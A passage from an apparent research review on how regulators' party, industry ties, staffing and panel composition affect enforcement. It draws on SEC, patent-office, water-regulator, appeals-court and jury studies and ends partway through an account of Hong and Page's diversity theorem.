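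Adding a separate term for every supervisor also improves the model's fit by chance. Suppose 80 supervisors handled the 456 penalties in the main analysis. Even with their names shuffled at random across the penalties, the supervisor terms would explain roughly 15 per cent of the variation in the amounts.

Supervisors can differ in experience, caution or skill at negotiation, just as restaurant inspectors differ in how many violations they record. The supervisor's share therefore doesn't isolate the effect of politics. Party could account for a small part of the difference between supervisors or for most of it.

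It is also unclear whether staff mainly influence the commissioners or the commissioners mainly influence staff. *The Partisanship of Financial Regulators* (Engelberg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2023) measures commissioners' partisanship by how often they used phrases typical of one party in Congress, such as "red tape" or "climate change". In the 2010s, partisanship reached its highest level since 1930, because more partisan commissioners replaced less partisan ones.

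Pandey, Shen and Wu found that the SEC was more likely to investigate firms whose politics differed from the commissioners', and that such firms paid higher penalties. According to *Partisan regulatory actions*, Simon Business School's summary of this research, attorneys follow the commissioners' preferences to advance their careers, and those in offices that brought more partisan cases were more likely to be promoted. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that defendants from the opposite party to the chair paid about 30 per cent less, after allowing for the supervisor's party. The two studies may conflict because they measured political differences in different ways, but the conflict is still a reason to be careful with both.

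### Harsher is not the same as more accurate

Even if supervisors treat political opponents more harshly, these results can't show which defendants got the right penalty. Democratic supervisors may punish Republicans too severely, or they may punish Republicans appropriately and be too lenient with fellow Democrats. Chen and colleagues similarly say that judging efficiency would require a benchmark for the best level of sanctions, which nobody has.

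They also doubt that attorneys set out to punish the other party. An attorney who questions a defendant under oath and reads their emails will learn a lot about the defendant's values. Attorneys who share those values may find an innocent explanation more plausible or compromise more easily, and they could do so without ever thinking about party.

An independent check on accuracy, such as the conviction rates in the Dallas police study, would help, but so few SEC defendants go to trial that there is little to compare. The lower dismissal rate in misaligned cases could mean that the evidence was better or that the attorneys were less willing to drop a bad case.

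The SEC results also differ from those of Ba and colleagues' police study, which had a stronger design and found no clear party difference. This may be because a patrol officer rarely knows a driver's politics, while an SEC attorney spends a year or more examining one person's affairs. The SEC result may also be partly an artefact of differences between the cases. The evidence so far isn't enough to choose firmly between these explanations.

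### Regulators' preferences and firms' costs

Similar violations can draw different penalties even when regulators have the same priorities. In *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, Kang and Silveira (2021) studied wastewater treatment plants in California, where nine regional boards enforce water pollution rules. Plants that committed similar violations often received different penalties. Kang and Silveira examined how much of this came from differences in regulators' priorities and how much from differences between the plants.

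They could not observe either directly, so they inferred both from a model. A plant chooses a level of negligence, a, which is the number of violations it can expect in a quarter. Being more careful costs money, and it costs some plants more than others. The plant settles on the level where

θb′(a) = e′(a)

The left side is what the plant saves by allowing one more violation. It depends on θ, which is higher for plants that find compliance expensive. The right side is the extra penalty the plant can expect. The regulator chooses the penalty schedule to keep down the sum of the plants' compliance costs, the harm from violations and the cost of imposing penalties. Two numbers describe its preferences: γ, the harm it sees in each violation, and ψ, the cost it bears for each extra dollar of penalty.

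Kang and Silveira estimated the plants' compliance costs using a change in enforcement. In 2005 and 2006 California introduced a computer system for tracking violations and a state office to help the regional boards, and penalties became more likely. The less a plant cuts its violations when expected penalties rise, the more expensive compliance must be for it. With these cost estimates, they could calculate which values of γ and ψ would make the actual penalties the regulator's best choice.

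Kang and Silveira then estimated that if every plant faced a regulator with the same, median preferences, the spread of penalties between plants would fall by only 11 per cent. They conclude that most of the disparity came from differences in the plants' compliance costs. Regulators set higher penalties for plants that would otherwise find it cheaper to pollute, which can be a sensible use of discretion even though it looks inconsistent from outside.

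That conclusion is uncertain because the confidence interval runs from a fall of 52 per cent to a rise of 9 per cent, so regulators' preferences might account for about half of the disparity or for none of it. The method also assumes that regulators know the range of costs each plant might face and choose penalties to suit their own goals. If regulators were careless or inconsistent instead, the results would still appear in the model as preferences or costs.

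The study lets regulators' "preferences" vary with the features of the plant and its surroundings, but it doesn't measure staff backgrounds such as race, party or training. It still bears on representation, because it found that regulators acted as if violations did more harm in counties with higher household incomes. Kang and Silveira take this as a sign that regulators respond to what local residents want, since richer people tend to spend more on a clean environment. This pattern is the reverse of what Liang and colleagues found at the EPA, where a representative workforce was associated with more enforcement in disadvantaged places.

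Water regulators have less room for judgement than SEC attorneys. In California, 95 per cent of recorded violations came from the plants' own reports, and a serious violation normally carried a minimum penalty of $3,000. Regulators' preferences may therefore matter less there than in a negotiation over whether an executive can keep working.

Even so, a regulator with very different preferences could have changed the results. Kang and Silveira simulated a "green regulator" who saw every violation as extremely harmful and almost no burden in imposing penalties. In the simulation, violations fell by half and penalties rose by 77 per cent. Kang and Silveira describe these assumptions as extreme, and no board in California came close to them. The 11 per cent figure suggests that the differences between actual regulators were too small, or too weakly related to penalties, to matter much.

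Removing discretion by applying a single schedule of penalties to all plants would have reduced violations by about 6 per cent overall, but increased them at many of the plants that posed a high threat to water quality. Tailored penalties could have achieved the same overall reduction with 2.5 per cent less in fines.

### Staff numbers and resources

An agency may enforce weakly because it has too few people or poor equipment, regardless of who works there. In California, violations in the early 2000s had a 42 per cent chance of drawing a penalty within four years. That chance doubled for violations from 2006 onwards, after regulators got a new computer system and a support office. Kang and Silveira estimate that the cost to a typical regulator of imposing an extra dollar of penalty fell from 86 cents to about 20 cents, while the harm regulators saw in a violation did not change significantly.

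The regional boards also had very unequal resources. In 2006–2007 the Colorado River board had about 109 permits per compliance staff member, compared with 539 in Los Angeles. If Los Angeles officials penalised fewer violations, their heavier workload would be an obvious explanation to rule out before considering their politics.

*Diminishing Regulatory Capacity and Corporate Political Disengagement* (Choi and Lee, 2024) compares the number of posts that 19 US states approved for their environmental agencies between 2000 and 2019 with the number of people who worked there. Agencies often fell short because they paid badly. For example, about a third of those who left North Carolina's agency in 2022 mentioned salary as a factor. Choi and Lee argue that such shortfalls are largely unrelated to state politics, which makes them a better test than comparing large agencies with small ones.

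A shortfall of 38 posts, in agencies that averaged about 1,000, was associated with 2.3 per cent fewer state inspections of firms that handle toxic chemicals. Inspections by the federal EPA also fell slightly, but enforcement actions did not change significantly. The shortage may have affected detection more than punishment, but enforcement actions are rarer than inspections, so changes in them are harder to measure.

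The estimate is hard to interpret because Choi and Lee also held the actual number of staff constant, so a larger shortfall means only that the state approved more posts. The effect of losing 38 people could therefore be larger than 2.3 per cent. Choi and Lee also did not know which posts were empty, and losing ten inspectors should affect inspections more than losing ten accountants.

None of this research compares the effects of staff numbers and staff backgrounds in the same agency, so it can't establish which matters more. The two effects are easy to confuse. Between 2008 and 2023 the number of attorneys at the SEC grew by 38 per cent. Strongly Democratic offices such as New York, Boston and San Francisco grew by 60 to 75 per cent, while the less Democratic offices in Miami and Salt Lake City grew by 22 to 36 per cent. If enforcement rose fastest in the most Democratic offices, the extra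 attorneys could be the whole reason. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem when they compare defendants under the same supervisor, but a study that compares whole offices has to account for it.

Staff numbers and composition can also change together. The pay rise of 2001–2002 was meant to keep attorneys at the SEC, and most of those who stayed because of it appear to have been Republicans.

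## Does a background in the regulated industry make regulators softer?

Officials seem to be softer on firms that used to employ them or might hire them later. It is much less clear that working in an industry makes them softer on it as a whole, and one large study of agency heads links private-sector careers with more enforcement.

### Capture, competence and bureaucratic capital

The capture hypothesis predicts that regulators with ties to the industry will be lenient. A regulator who spent ten years at a bank may see its practices as normal, which *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door* (Katic, 2015) describes as cognitive capture. One who hopes to work at a bank has a more selfish reason to be lenient, because a harsh decision could offend a future employer.

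The competence hypothesis predicts better and often tougher enforcement. A former bank employee knows where banks hide their losses, and an official who wants to leave can impress employers by winning difficult cases. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) point out in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* that officials' incentives depend heavily on why firms hire former officials. If firms want technical skill, ambitious officials have a reason to work hard at enforcement. If firms want influence over the officials who remain, ambitious officials have a reason to make friends instead.

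Bureaucratic capital is the knowledge and contacts that an official builds up in government and can later sell. An official who helps write a 900-page rule becomes valuable to every company that has to follow it, and so has a reason to make rules complicated. Brezis and Cariolle found in *State Connections and Inequality of Influence in the US Banking Sector* that regulators who had created a lot of this capital were more likely to get jobs at the five biggest American banks.

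A fall in enforcement among officials with industry ties would therefore suggest capture, but a rise could come from either competence or self-interest.

Evidence about officials who leave for industry is a poor guide to whom an agency should recruit. An agency can decide whether to hire from industry, but almost any official may want to move there later, including one who has never worked outside government.

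### Accountants who review their old firm's clients

The best evidence on regulators who come from industry concerns the SEC accountants who review companies' published accounts. An outside auditor, paid by the company, has already checked these accounts. Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit most public companies, and most of the SEC's accountants used to work for one of them, so they sometimes review accounts that their old firm approved.

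Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, in *Conflicted Regulators*, used public-records requests to trace the careers of over 250 of these accountants, and studied more than 19,000 of their reviews. They called an examiner "connected" if the examiner used to work for the company's auditor. A former Deloitte accountant is connected when reviewing a Deloitte client, but not a KPMG client.

Connected examiners made fewer comments about the accounting and pushed back less when companies replied. This alone is weak evidence that they were softer, because they may have known their old firm's methods well enough to see that nothing was wrong. Kubic and colleagues therefore looked separately at accounts known to contain an error because the company later had to correct and reissue them. Teams with a connected examiner were about 30 per cent less likely to catch the error.

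This is an unusually good test of detection because every case contained an error, and the researchers knew which errors examiners had missed. But the sample leaves out errors that nobody ever found. If connected examiners miss more errors, they probably missed more of those too, so the true gap could be larger.

McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* gives the detection rates from the version of the study published in The Accounting Review. Teams without a connected examiner caught 32 per cent of errors, while teams with one caught 16 to 19 per cent, depending on team size. That is a drop of 41 to 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in the working paper. Revisions to the study, or adjustments for differences between companies, may explain the discrepancy.

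The gap had two causes. Connected examiners were less likely to ask about the part of the accounts that turned out to be wrong. When they did ask, the company was less likely to correct the accounts in response. The second problem is closer to weak enforcement than to poor detection, and the overall figure combines both problems.

The effect was strongest in an examiner's first three to five years at the SEC and then faded. It was also weaker for examiners who had worked longer elsewhere between leaving the accounting firm and joining the SEC. This makes it less likely that managers simply gave connected examiners the errors that were hardest to spot, unless they stopped doing so as the examiners gained experience.

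The pattern of assignments is also reassuring. In their first year, examiners had only a 3 per cent chance of getting a company that their old firm audited. In the second year the chance rose to 25 per cent, which is roughly what one would expect if managers ignored the connection and the four firms had similar numbers of clients. The SEC's restriction therefore seems to end well before the bias does. By comparison, the American Accounting Association bars members from reviewing work from a former institution for five years.

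In *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, Toynbee stresses that the examiners had no financial stake in the outcome. She thinks their old professional loyalties weaken as they get used to the SEC. This is plausible, but some examiners may have hoped to return to their old firms. Toynbee mentions Treasury tax lawyers who wrote rules that benefited their former firms' clients and then went back to those firms with promotions. If the examiners who want to return mostly leave within a few years, the effect would fade for that reason too.

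This doesn't mean that former industry accountants are worse at the job than other people. According to McCombs School of Business, 76 per cent of the reviewers had ties to one of the four big firms, so many of the "unconnected" reviewers also came from industry but were reviewing another firm's clients. The SEC could avoid much of the problem by, for example, assigning former KPMG staff to review Deloitte's clients.

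### Agency heads with private-sector careers

At the top of agencies, the results appear to point the other way. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, traced the careers of people who ran 50 US federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Agencies took 53 per cent more enforcement actions a year when a "revolving-door" regulator was in charge. The estimate comes from the model

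log(1 + actions) = β × Revolving + controls + agency and year fixed effects + error

Here β is 0.422, which gives an increase of 53 per cent (exp(0.422) − 1 = 0.53). Without the controls for the head's sex, party and age, β is 0.312 and the increase is 37 per cent.

Duchin and Wang also report that the annual value of penalties was 486 per cent higher, but this figure is hard to take literally. Agencies imposed no penalties in at least a quarter of the observations, and on a logarithmic scale an increase from zero to $1 million counts about twenty times as much as an increase from $1 million to $2 million. Much of the 486 per cent may therefore depend on whether an agency imposed any penalties that year.

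The results are correlations. A president who wants tougher enforcement at an agency might appoint an experienced lawyer from private practice and raise the agency's budget at the same time. Duchin and Wang also credit each penalty to whoever was in charge on the day it was imposed, even though a predecessor may have opened the case.

A more basic problem is that, by a rough calculation, two fifths of the comparison group also came from the private sector. Agency heads count as revolving-door regulators only if they spent more than six months in the private sector both before and after running the agency. About 69 per cent of the heads had worked in the private sector before, but only 48 per cent met both conditions.

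Defining revolving-door regulators by the jobs they take later can create a difference between them and other regulators even where background has no effect. Suppose ten agency heads come from industry. Five of them bring 60 cases a year and five bring 40, so they average 50, the same as ten heads who have worked only in government. Companies then hire only the five who bring 60. Those five count as revolving-door regulators and average 60 cases, while the other fifteen heads average about 47. The gap of about 13 cases comes entirely from whom the companies hired.

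This could well have happened, because Duchin and Wang also found that heads of agencies that enforced more later worked for firms with higher sales per employee. They suggest that the prospect of a good job encourages enforcement, but firms may just prefer capable people. A fairer test of industry background would ignore what people did after leaving office.

Private-sector experience is also a loose measure of ties to the regulated industry, since a lawyer who spent years suing polluters would count the same as a former oil executive. Practising law was the most common private-sector job before office (42 per cent), well ahead of corporate executive (22 per cent).

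*Navigating the Revolving Door* summarizes a later version, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025), which has an extra author and was still a working paper. The summary gives the same definition and main findings, and it describes the results as correlations.

Duchin and Wang favour bureaucratic capital as an explanation, partly because revolving-door regulators oversaw more complex rules. These regulators' rules were longer than the median 58 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for other heads. The difference remained after adjustments, though the evidence for it was weak. Long rules may also be thorough ones, and it is hard to tell from a word count whether anyone made them complicated on purpose.

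Stricter rules increase demand for people who understand them. Emery and Faccio (2025) found in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* that companies appointed 10 to 29 per cent more former regulators after a large (one standard deviation) increase in the restrictions they faced. This demand gives regulators a motive to write more rules, but the finding does not show that they act on it.

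A smaller test among SEC trial lawyers has the advantage of using only their earlier jobs. In 195 pairings of a lawyer and a case, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. The sample is small, and working for a law firm that defends companies is a less direct tie to the industry than working for the companies themselves.

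### Broadcasters and insurance agents in public office

An older dispute concerns the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting. According to Emery and Faccio, Gormley found in 1979 that moves from the industry to the commission were associated with more decisions in broadcasters' favour, while Cohen found in 1986 that commissioners' industry background did not help explain their votes. But Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao cite both studies in *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) as evidence against a pro-industry bias. Because specialists disagree about what Gormley found, his study gives little support to either side.

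Votes may also be a poor measure of softness, because officials can do more for an industry by choosing which questions come up. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Government Priorities are Shaped by the Professional Background of Legislators* describes research on American state legislatures, which make most of the country's insurance law. Former insurance professionals held about 2.5 per cent of the seats in 30 states but sponsored a little over 6 per cent of the insurance bills. They had a part in about 13 per cent of the bills when the researchers also counted cosponsors and committee members.

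The researchers classified 500 bills by whether they would help insurers' profits, then trained a computer to classify the rest of a set of about 3,200. About 48 per cent of the former insurance professionals' bills were friendly to the industry, compared with 42 per cent of other members' bills. Because the former insurance professionals' bills made up only 6 per cent of the total, this six-point gap raises the overall share of friendly bills by less than half a point.

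The possible effect on bills that never appeared is much larger. Legislatures with more insurance professionals considered fewer insurance bills and amendments, and the researchers calculate that raising these members' share from zero to 5 per cent would mean about 270 fewer. They suggest that former insurance professionals keep reforms off the agenda. However, the study compares states, and a state with many insurance professionals in office probably has a large insurance industry, which could block bills by lobbying. Legislators are also much freer to choose their causes than a regulator's staff are.

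### Officials who later take jobs in industry

Patent examiners are the clearest case of leniency towards future employers. They decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave to join law firms that apply for patents for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million applications to the examiners who handled them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners who moved to private firms had a grant rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for their future employers, a relative increase of 12.6 to 17.6 per cent.

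The patent office assigns applications almost at random, so examiners could not produce this gap by picking easy applications from firms they liked. But a firm might notice that an examiner approves its applications and offer that examiner a job. The leniency would then cause the job offer, even if the examiner had never thought about leaving.

To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other firms close to the future employer. An examiner who wants to work in a particular city doesn't know which firm there will have a vacancy, and so has a reason to please several of them. Examiners were more lenient towards these neighbouring firms too, although the firms did not hire them. The patents that examiners granted to future employers also received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards.

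Tabakovic and Wollmann think this points to capture, although it need not have involved an explicit deal. They also caution that the examiners who leave may do better work overall, and that banning such moves could discourage talented people from becoming examiners.

At the SEC, deHaan and colleagues found almost the opposite. They followed 336 trial lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. Of these lawyers, 31 per cent left for private law firms. In cases with monetary damages, those who later left won larger amounts than the others. They were about as likely as the others to refer a case for criminal prosecution or to charge the chief executive.

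The difference was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Joining a firm in the top quarter by number of such cases, rather than the median firm, was associated with 28 per cent more in damages and with increases of 6.8 per cent in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and 7.4 per cent in the likelihood of charges against the chief executive. These firms may want lawyers who have shown that they can win such cases. Lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff had weaker results on some outcomes, perhaps because their new employers valued connections more.

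The best lawyers may win bigger cases and get more job offers even if they don't work harder to attract those offers. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for education and experience, but these are only rough measures of ability. They also had no data on investigations that lawyers dropped before filing charges, when it would be easiest to do a future employer a favour.

Katic used timing to separate influence from expertise in a study of genetically modified crops. Seed companies with ties to a regulator at the US Department of Agriculture got better outcomes while that person was still in government. The advantage disappeared once the regulator joined the company, when expertise should have helped most. Companies with poor regulatory records were more likely to form these ties, so they may have been seeking help.

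### Conflicts of interest in drug approval

Emery and Faccio cite research by Bien and Prasad on 55 doctors who reviewed cancer drugs for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2001 and 2010. Fifteen of them later worked or consulted for the drug industry. This shows that the potential conflict of interest is common, but not that the fifteen were easier on drug companies as reviewers.

The FDA also consults committees of outside experts, whose conflicts of interest can be more immediate. A cancer specialist might receive consulting fees from drug companies while advising on whether to approve a drug. Evidence on former employees is a weak guide to such cases, because the specialist could still lose those fees.

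German research on regulators who sit on company boards is more relevant. Duchin and Wang describe a study by Heese, which found fewer enforcement actions against German firms after the firms appointed serving regulators to their boards. If expert advisers respond to current ties in the same way, fees from the company whose drug is under review should influence them more than an old job elsewhere in the industry. But the appointments may not explain the drop in enforcement, since a company may appoint a regulator because it expects its circumstances to change. Taking enforcement action is also very different from voting on scientific evidence.

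### What cooling-off periods reveal

US law bars senior federal officials from contacting their former agency on anyone's behalf for a year after they leave. This cooling-off period applies only above a salary threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used the rule to study officials who were still in government, which let them avoid comparing people by their later careers.

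If officials care about jobs in industry, some should prefer to earn slightly less than the threshold. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found unusually large numbers of salaries just below it in 33 agencies. They estimate that 49 per cent of the staff in those agencies responded to the rule, giving up an average of about $6,400 a year. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found similar behaviour among congressional staff after a 2007 law restricted lobbying by those who earned more than a certain amount.

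The SEC is a useful test because it was exempt from the rule until 2013. Salaries there began to cluster below the threshold only in 2014, when the rule took effect. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared how enforcement changed among attorneys above and below the threshold. Those above it, whose outside opportunities had become less valuable, increased their enforcement activity relative to those below. This suggests that the prospect of an industry job had been making them more lenient.

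Sorting could explain part of the result. Once the rule applied, attorneys who wanted industry jobs had a reason to stay below the threshold, which would leave attorneys less interested in those jobs above it. That would still suggest that people who want industry jobs enforce less, but it wouldn't suggest that the rule changed how anyone behaved.

This does not necessarily contradict deHaan and colleagues. The most capable attorneys may enforce harder than their colleagues and also get the best offers, even if the hope of an offer makes each of them a little softer than they would otherwise be. The two studies also measured different things, since deHaan and colleagues looked only at accounting cases that the SEC had already filed in court.

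Longer cooling-off periods may not achieve much. In a simulation by Kalmenovitz and colleagues (*Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, 2023), extending the restriction to two years reduced leniency by only 0.5 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 per cent. Leniency fell so little partly because more officials kept their salaries below the threshold that triggers the restriction. Doubling the chance of catching lenient officials halved leniency but reduced the supply of recruits by 4.1 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but supervision has the advantage that officials cannot escape it by accepting a lower salary.

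### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement concerns how close the official was to the firm that stood to gain.

| Study | Officials | Connection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubic and colleagues | SEC accountants | Former employer audited the company | Caught fewer known errors |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent examiners | Future employer applied for the patent | Granted more patents |
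| Kalmenovitz and colleagues | Higher-paid SEC attorneys | Possible future job in industry | Enforced more once a rule made such jobs less valuable |
| deHaan and colleagues | SEC trial lawyers | Future job at a law firm | Similar or tougher results |
| deHaan and colleagues | SEC trial lawyers | Past job at a law firm | No systematic difference |
| Duchin and Wang | Agency heads | Any private-sector jobs before and after | More enforcement |

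Accountants and patent examiners were softer in cases that directly affected a past or future employer or its clients. Most moves between government and industry involve a looser connection. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that 495 directors and executives of the largest US companies had worked in government, but only 128 had stayed in the same sector. A former defence official on the board of a supermarket chain had little opportunity to favour the chain while in government.

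The type of work probably matters too. When an SEC accountant fails to ask a question, outsiders may never notice, so leniency is easy and diligence earns little credit. A lawsuit against a chief executive is public, so law firms can see how well the SEC's lawyer handled it. Competence should therefore matter more where future employers can see good work and have a use for it.

Seniority is harder to assess. Agency heads have public reputations and set priorities for thousands of people, so they may well respond to different incentives from junior staff. But the study of agency heads has the weakest design in the table. The studies of accountants and patent examiners, which found leniency, relied on known errors or nearly random assignment. If researchers studied agency heads with equally good methods, the apparent advantage of private-sector experience might shrink or disappear.

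## Do mixed panels decide differently from uniform ones?

Many AI oversight bodies are committees, where a member with an unusual background can be outvoted every time but may still change how the others vote. The best evidence on this comes from the US Courts of Appeals, the federal courts just below the Supreme Court, where three judges chosen almost at random decide each case by majority. A single woman or Black judge on a panel does seem to change colleagues' votes, but only in a few kinds of case.

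A hypothetical example shows why a panel member's effect on colleagues matters. Suppose three men decide cases by majority, and each votes for the plaintiff 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The plaintiff then wins 3(0.3)² − 2(0.3)³ = 21.6 per cent of cases. Replacing one man with a woman who votes for plaintiffs 40 per cent of the time raises this to only 25.8 per cent. If her presence also raises each remaining man's rate to 43 per cent, plaintiffs win 38.1 per cent of cases.

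### Women on appeals court panels

Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010), in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, examined votes in 13 areas of law, including abortion, disability and environmental protection. They could not simply rely on random assignment, because judges sometimes swap places and some regional courts have more women or more liberal men than others. Instead they used matching, which compares votes by similar judges in similar cases. For each vote they estimated a propensity score,

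e(X) = Pr(T = 1 | X)

where T equals one if a man sat with at least one woman and X stands for the judge's ideology, region and other characteristics. They then paired each man's vote on a mixed panel with the vote on an all-male panel that had the closest score.

In cases about sex discrimination at work, male judges were 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to vote for the plaintiff when a woman was on the panel. The regression coefficients imply that, before matching, men voted for the plaintiff about 30 per cent of the time on all-male panels and 43 per cent on mixed ones, while women did so about 44 per cent of the time. A comparison of men and women on the same panels would therefore show almost no difference, even though adding a woman considerably changed how the men voted. The contagion Meier describes would hide an effect of staff composition in the same way.

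Boyd and colleagues found no consistent effect in the other 12 areas. Apparent effects in disability and death penalty cases disappeared after matching. Testing 13 areas gives about an even chance of at least one false positive, but the effect on men in sex discrimination cases is too strong to dismiss as one. Boyd and colleagues appear to have calculated the margins of error as if each vote were independent, although judges on a panel usually agree. By a rough calculation, the effect would still be significant if all the men on a panel always voted together, but by a smaller margin.

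The study compares four accounts of how women might affect a court.

| Account | Do women vote differently? | Do they change men's votes? |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women see the world differently | Yes, in most areas of law | No |
| Women protect the interests of women | Yes, in cases that mainly affect women | No |
| Women have useful information from their careers | Yes, mainly in sex discrimination cases | Yes, in the same cases |
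| Training and the job make judges alike | No | No |

Boyd and colleagues favour the information account, the only one that predicts a change in men's votes. A woman who has worked in a mostly male profession may know more about discrimination there, and her colleagues may find her credible on the subject. But the same reasoning might apply to sexual harassment cases, where the study found no effect. Farhang and Wawro did find differences between men and women in a larger set of harassment cases, so the null result may not be conclusive.

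*Broadening Diversity on the Bench* (2018) also found that a judge's sex and race had no significant effect on the judge's own vote, but that having at least one woman or Black judge on a panel made a liberal decision more likely. It found this second effect with all cases pooled, which is hard to reconcile with the 12 areas where Boyd and colleagues found no effect. Pooling makes small effects easier to detect, but it can also hide that they come from a few areas of law.

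### Black judges and their colleagues

The effect of a Black judge appears to be larger. Kastellec (2013), in *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts*, studied 182 challenges to affirmative action programmes between 1971 and 2008. Panels without a Black judge upheld the programme in about 53 per cent of cases, while panels with at least one upheld it in 27 of 30. Non-Black judges voted to uphold 81 per cent of the time when they sat with a Black colleague and 53 per cent when they did not. The gap was still about 25 to 30 points after adjustment for ideology, the other judges on the panel and similar factors.

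About 90 per cent of the votes by Black judges came from Democratic appointees, so this might be an effect of party. To check, Kastellec looked at Republican judges who were not Black. They voted to uphold about 36 per cent of the time when they sat with two other Republicans, and replacing one of those Republicans with a non-Black Democrat made almost no difference. When they sat with one Black Democrat and one Republican, the figure was 86 per cent, higher even than the 67 per cent when they sat with two non-Black Democrats. Party alone can't easily explain this pattern, but it rests on very few votes, since only 58 in the whole study came from judges sitting with a Black colleague.

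A later study, *Race, Context, and Judging on the Courts of Appeals* (Kastellec, 2020), shows that the effect can depend on the details of a case. It covers 515 death penalty appeals from 1973 to 1995. When the defendant was Black, a panel with one Black judge was 23 percentage points more likely to overturn the conviction or sentence than a panel with none. The judge's race made no detectable difference for other defendants. Adding a non-Black Democrat did not have the same effect in Black defendants' cases.

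The comparison within one area of law is useful because anything that made mixed panels generally more lenient should have helped white defendants too. But only 61 panels included a Black judge, at most 26 of those heard a Black defendant's appeal, and only six Black judges were involved. Kastellec found similar results when he left out each of the six in turn. He also cites research in Israel by Grossman and colleagues, which found that adding an Arab judge to a panel helped Arab defendants and made no difference to Jewish ones.

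### All-white jury pools

Unlike judges, jurors are not professionals and have no shared careers to protect. In *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010) studied felony trials in Florida, using chance day-to-day variation in the jury pool, the group from which lawyers and judges select jurors. Juries from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool contained at least one Black person.

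Lawyers can reject some potential jurors without giving a reason, so the racial makeup of the final jury partly reflects their strategy in that case. Comparing jury pools instead of juries avoids this serious problem. Anwar and colleagues found a much larger effect from the pool's racial makeup than a simple correlation between the jury's racial makeup and convictions would suggest.

A Black candidate in the jury pool could affect the verdict without taking part in deliberations. A prosecutor who uses a challenge to remove that candidate has one fewer left to remove a white candidate with similar views, so the final jury could be all white and still less inclined to convict. White defendants were convicted more often when the pool included a Black member, so the change was not simply greater leniency. For a committee, the equivalent would be a wider list of candidates that changed who got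 appointed, even if none of the additional candidates got a seat.

### How one member changes a group

The most obvious way a mixed panel might decide differently is by considering new information. Kastellec's earlier article describes an experiment by Sommers, who randomly assigned people to mock juries with either no Black members or two Black members and four others. The juries watched a simulated trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault. The mixed juries deliberated longer and discussed a wider range of information. Much of the difference came from their non-Black jurors, who raised more facts and made fewer errors than jurors on the juries with no Black members.

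People may also change their minds because they anticipate disagreement. Sommers had jurors vote privately after seeing who was in their group but before anyone spoke. Non-Black jurors in mixed groups were already less likely to vote guilty. They may have thought harder about a case they expected to argue over, or they may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. Justice Antonin Scalia described something similar when he said Thurgood Marshall, the first Black Supreme Court justice, could be persuasive "just by sitting there".

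Bargaining is harder to see in voting records. A judge who disagrees can offer to join the majority if it narrows its ruling, and the majority may accept to avoid a public dissent. The vote count would then show three judges in agreement but not the concession. Panels also decide whether their opinion will bind later courts. *How policy influence varies with race and gender in the US courts* proposes that diverse panels are less likely to issue binding opinions because they have a wider range of views and deliberate longer. A lone member could then change the outcome of a case but have less influence on the law.

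A lone judge who disagrees with the rest of a panel may still sign the majority's decision, because writing a dissent takes time and can strain relations with colleagues. This would make diversity look less important than it is, because the disagreement never enters the record. Black judges can't have given in often in the affirmative action cases, since they cast only two of their 32 votes against a programme.

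The Republican judges' votes help a little in choosing between these routes. If they had only been going along with a colleague's liberal vote, one non-Black Democrat should have influenced them too. Kastellec therefore thinks information or mere presence is more likely. The data can't separate those two, because nobody outside the panel hears the judges deliberate.

### Critical mass

Critical mass is the number or share of members a group needs before it can influence a committee's decisions. A common version of the idea is that colleagues can ignore one woman on a board as a token, while several women can support one another. The court and jury studies suggest that one member can sometimes be enough.

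These studies provide very little evidence about what a second or third Black or female member adds. Testing for a threshold means comparing panels with no such members, one, two and so on, and almost all the mixed panels had just one. Only two of the 182 affirmative action panels had two Black judges, and none of the death penalty panels did. Boyd and colleagues had too few panels with two women to analyse them separately. In factories, mixed audit teams recorded about as many violations as all-female ones, but that comparison doesn't identify a threshold either.

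Party is the only trait for which researchers have data on every mix of panel members, and the results don't show a single threshold. In death penalty appeals, all-Republican panels granted relief about 15 per cent of the time, panels with both parties 20 to 30 per cent and all-Democratic panels about 50 per cent. The largest jump was between panels with one Republican and panels with none. In affirmative action cases, however, all-Democratic panels decided much like panels with two Democrats and one Republican. A jump at two members would be hard to interpret, because two judges out of three can outvote the third without persuading them.

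### Hong and Page's theorem

A separate argument for mixed groups comes from mathematics. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine solvers who search a set of possible solutions for the best one, x*. The function V gives the value of each solution. If a solver starts at x, its search stops at φ(x). The theorem assumes that:

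- a search never makes things worse, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x), and repeating it gains nothing, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x);
- no solver finds x* from every starting point;
- at any solution other than x*, at least one solver in the pool can make progress;
- one solver is better on average than all the others.

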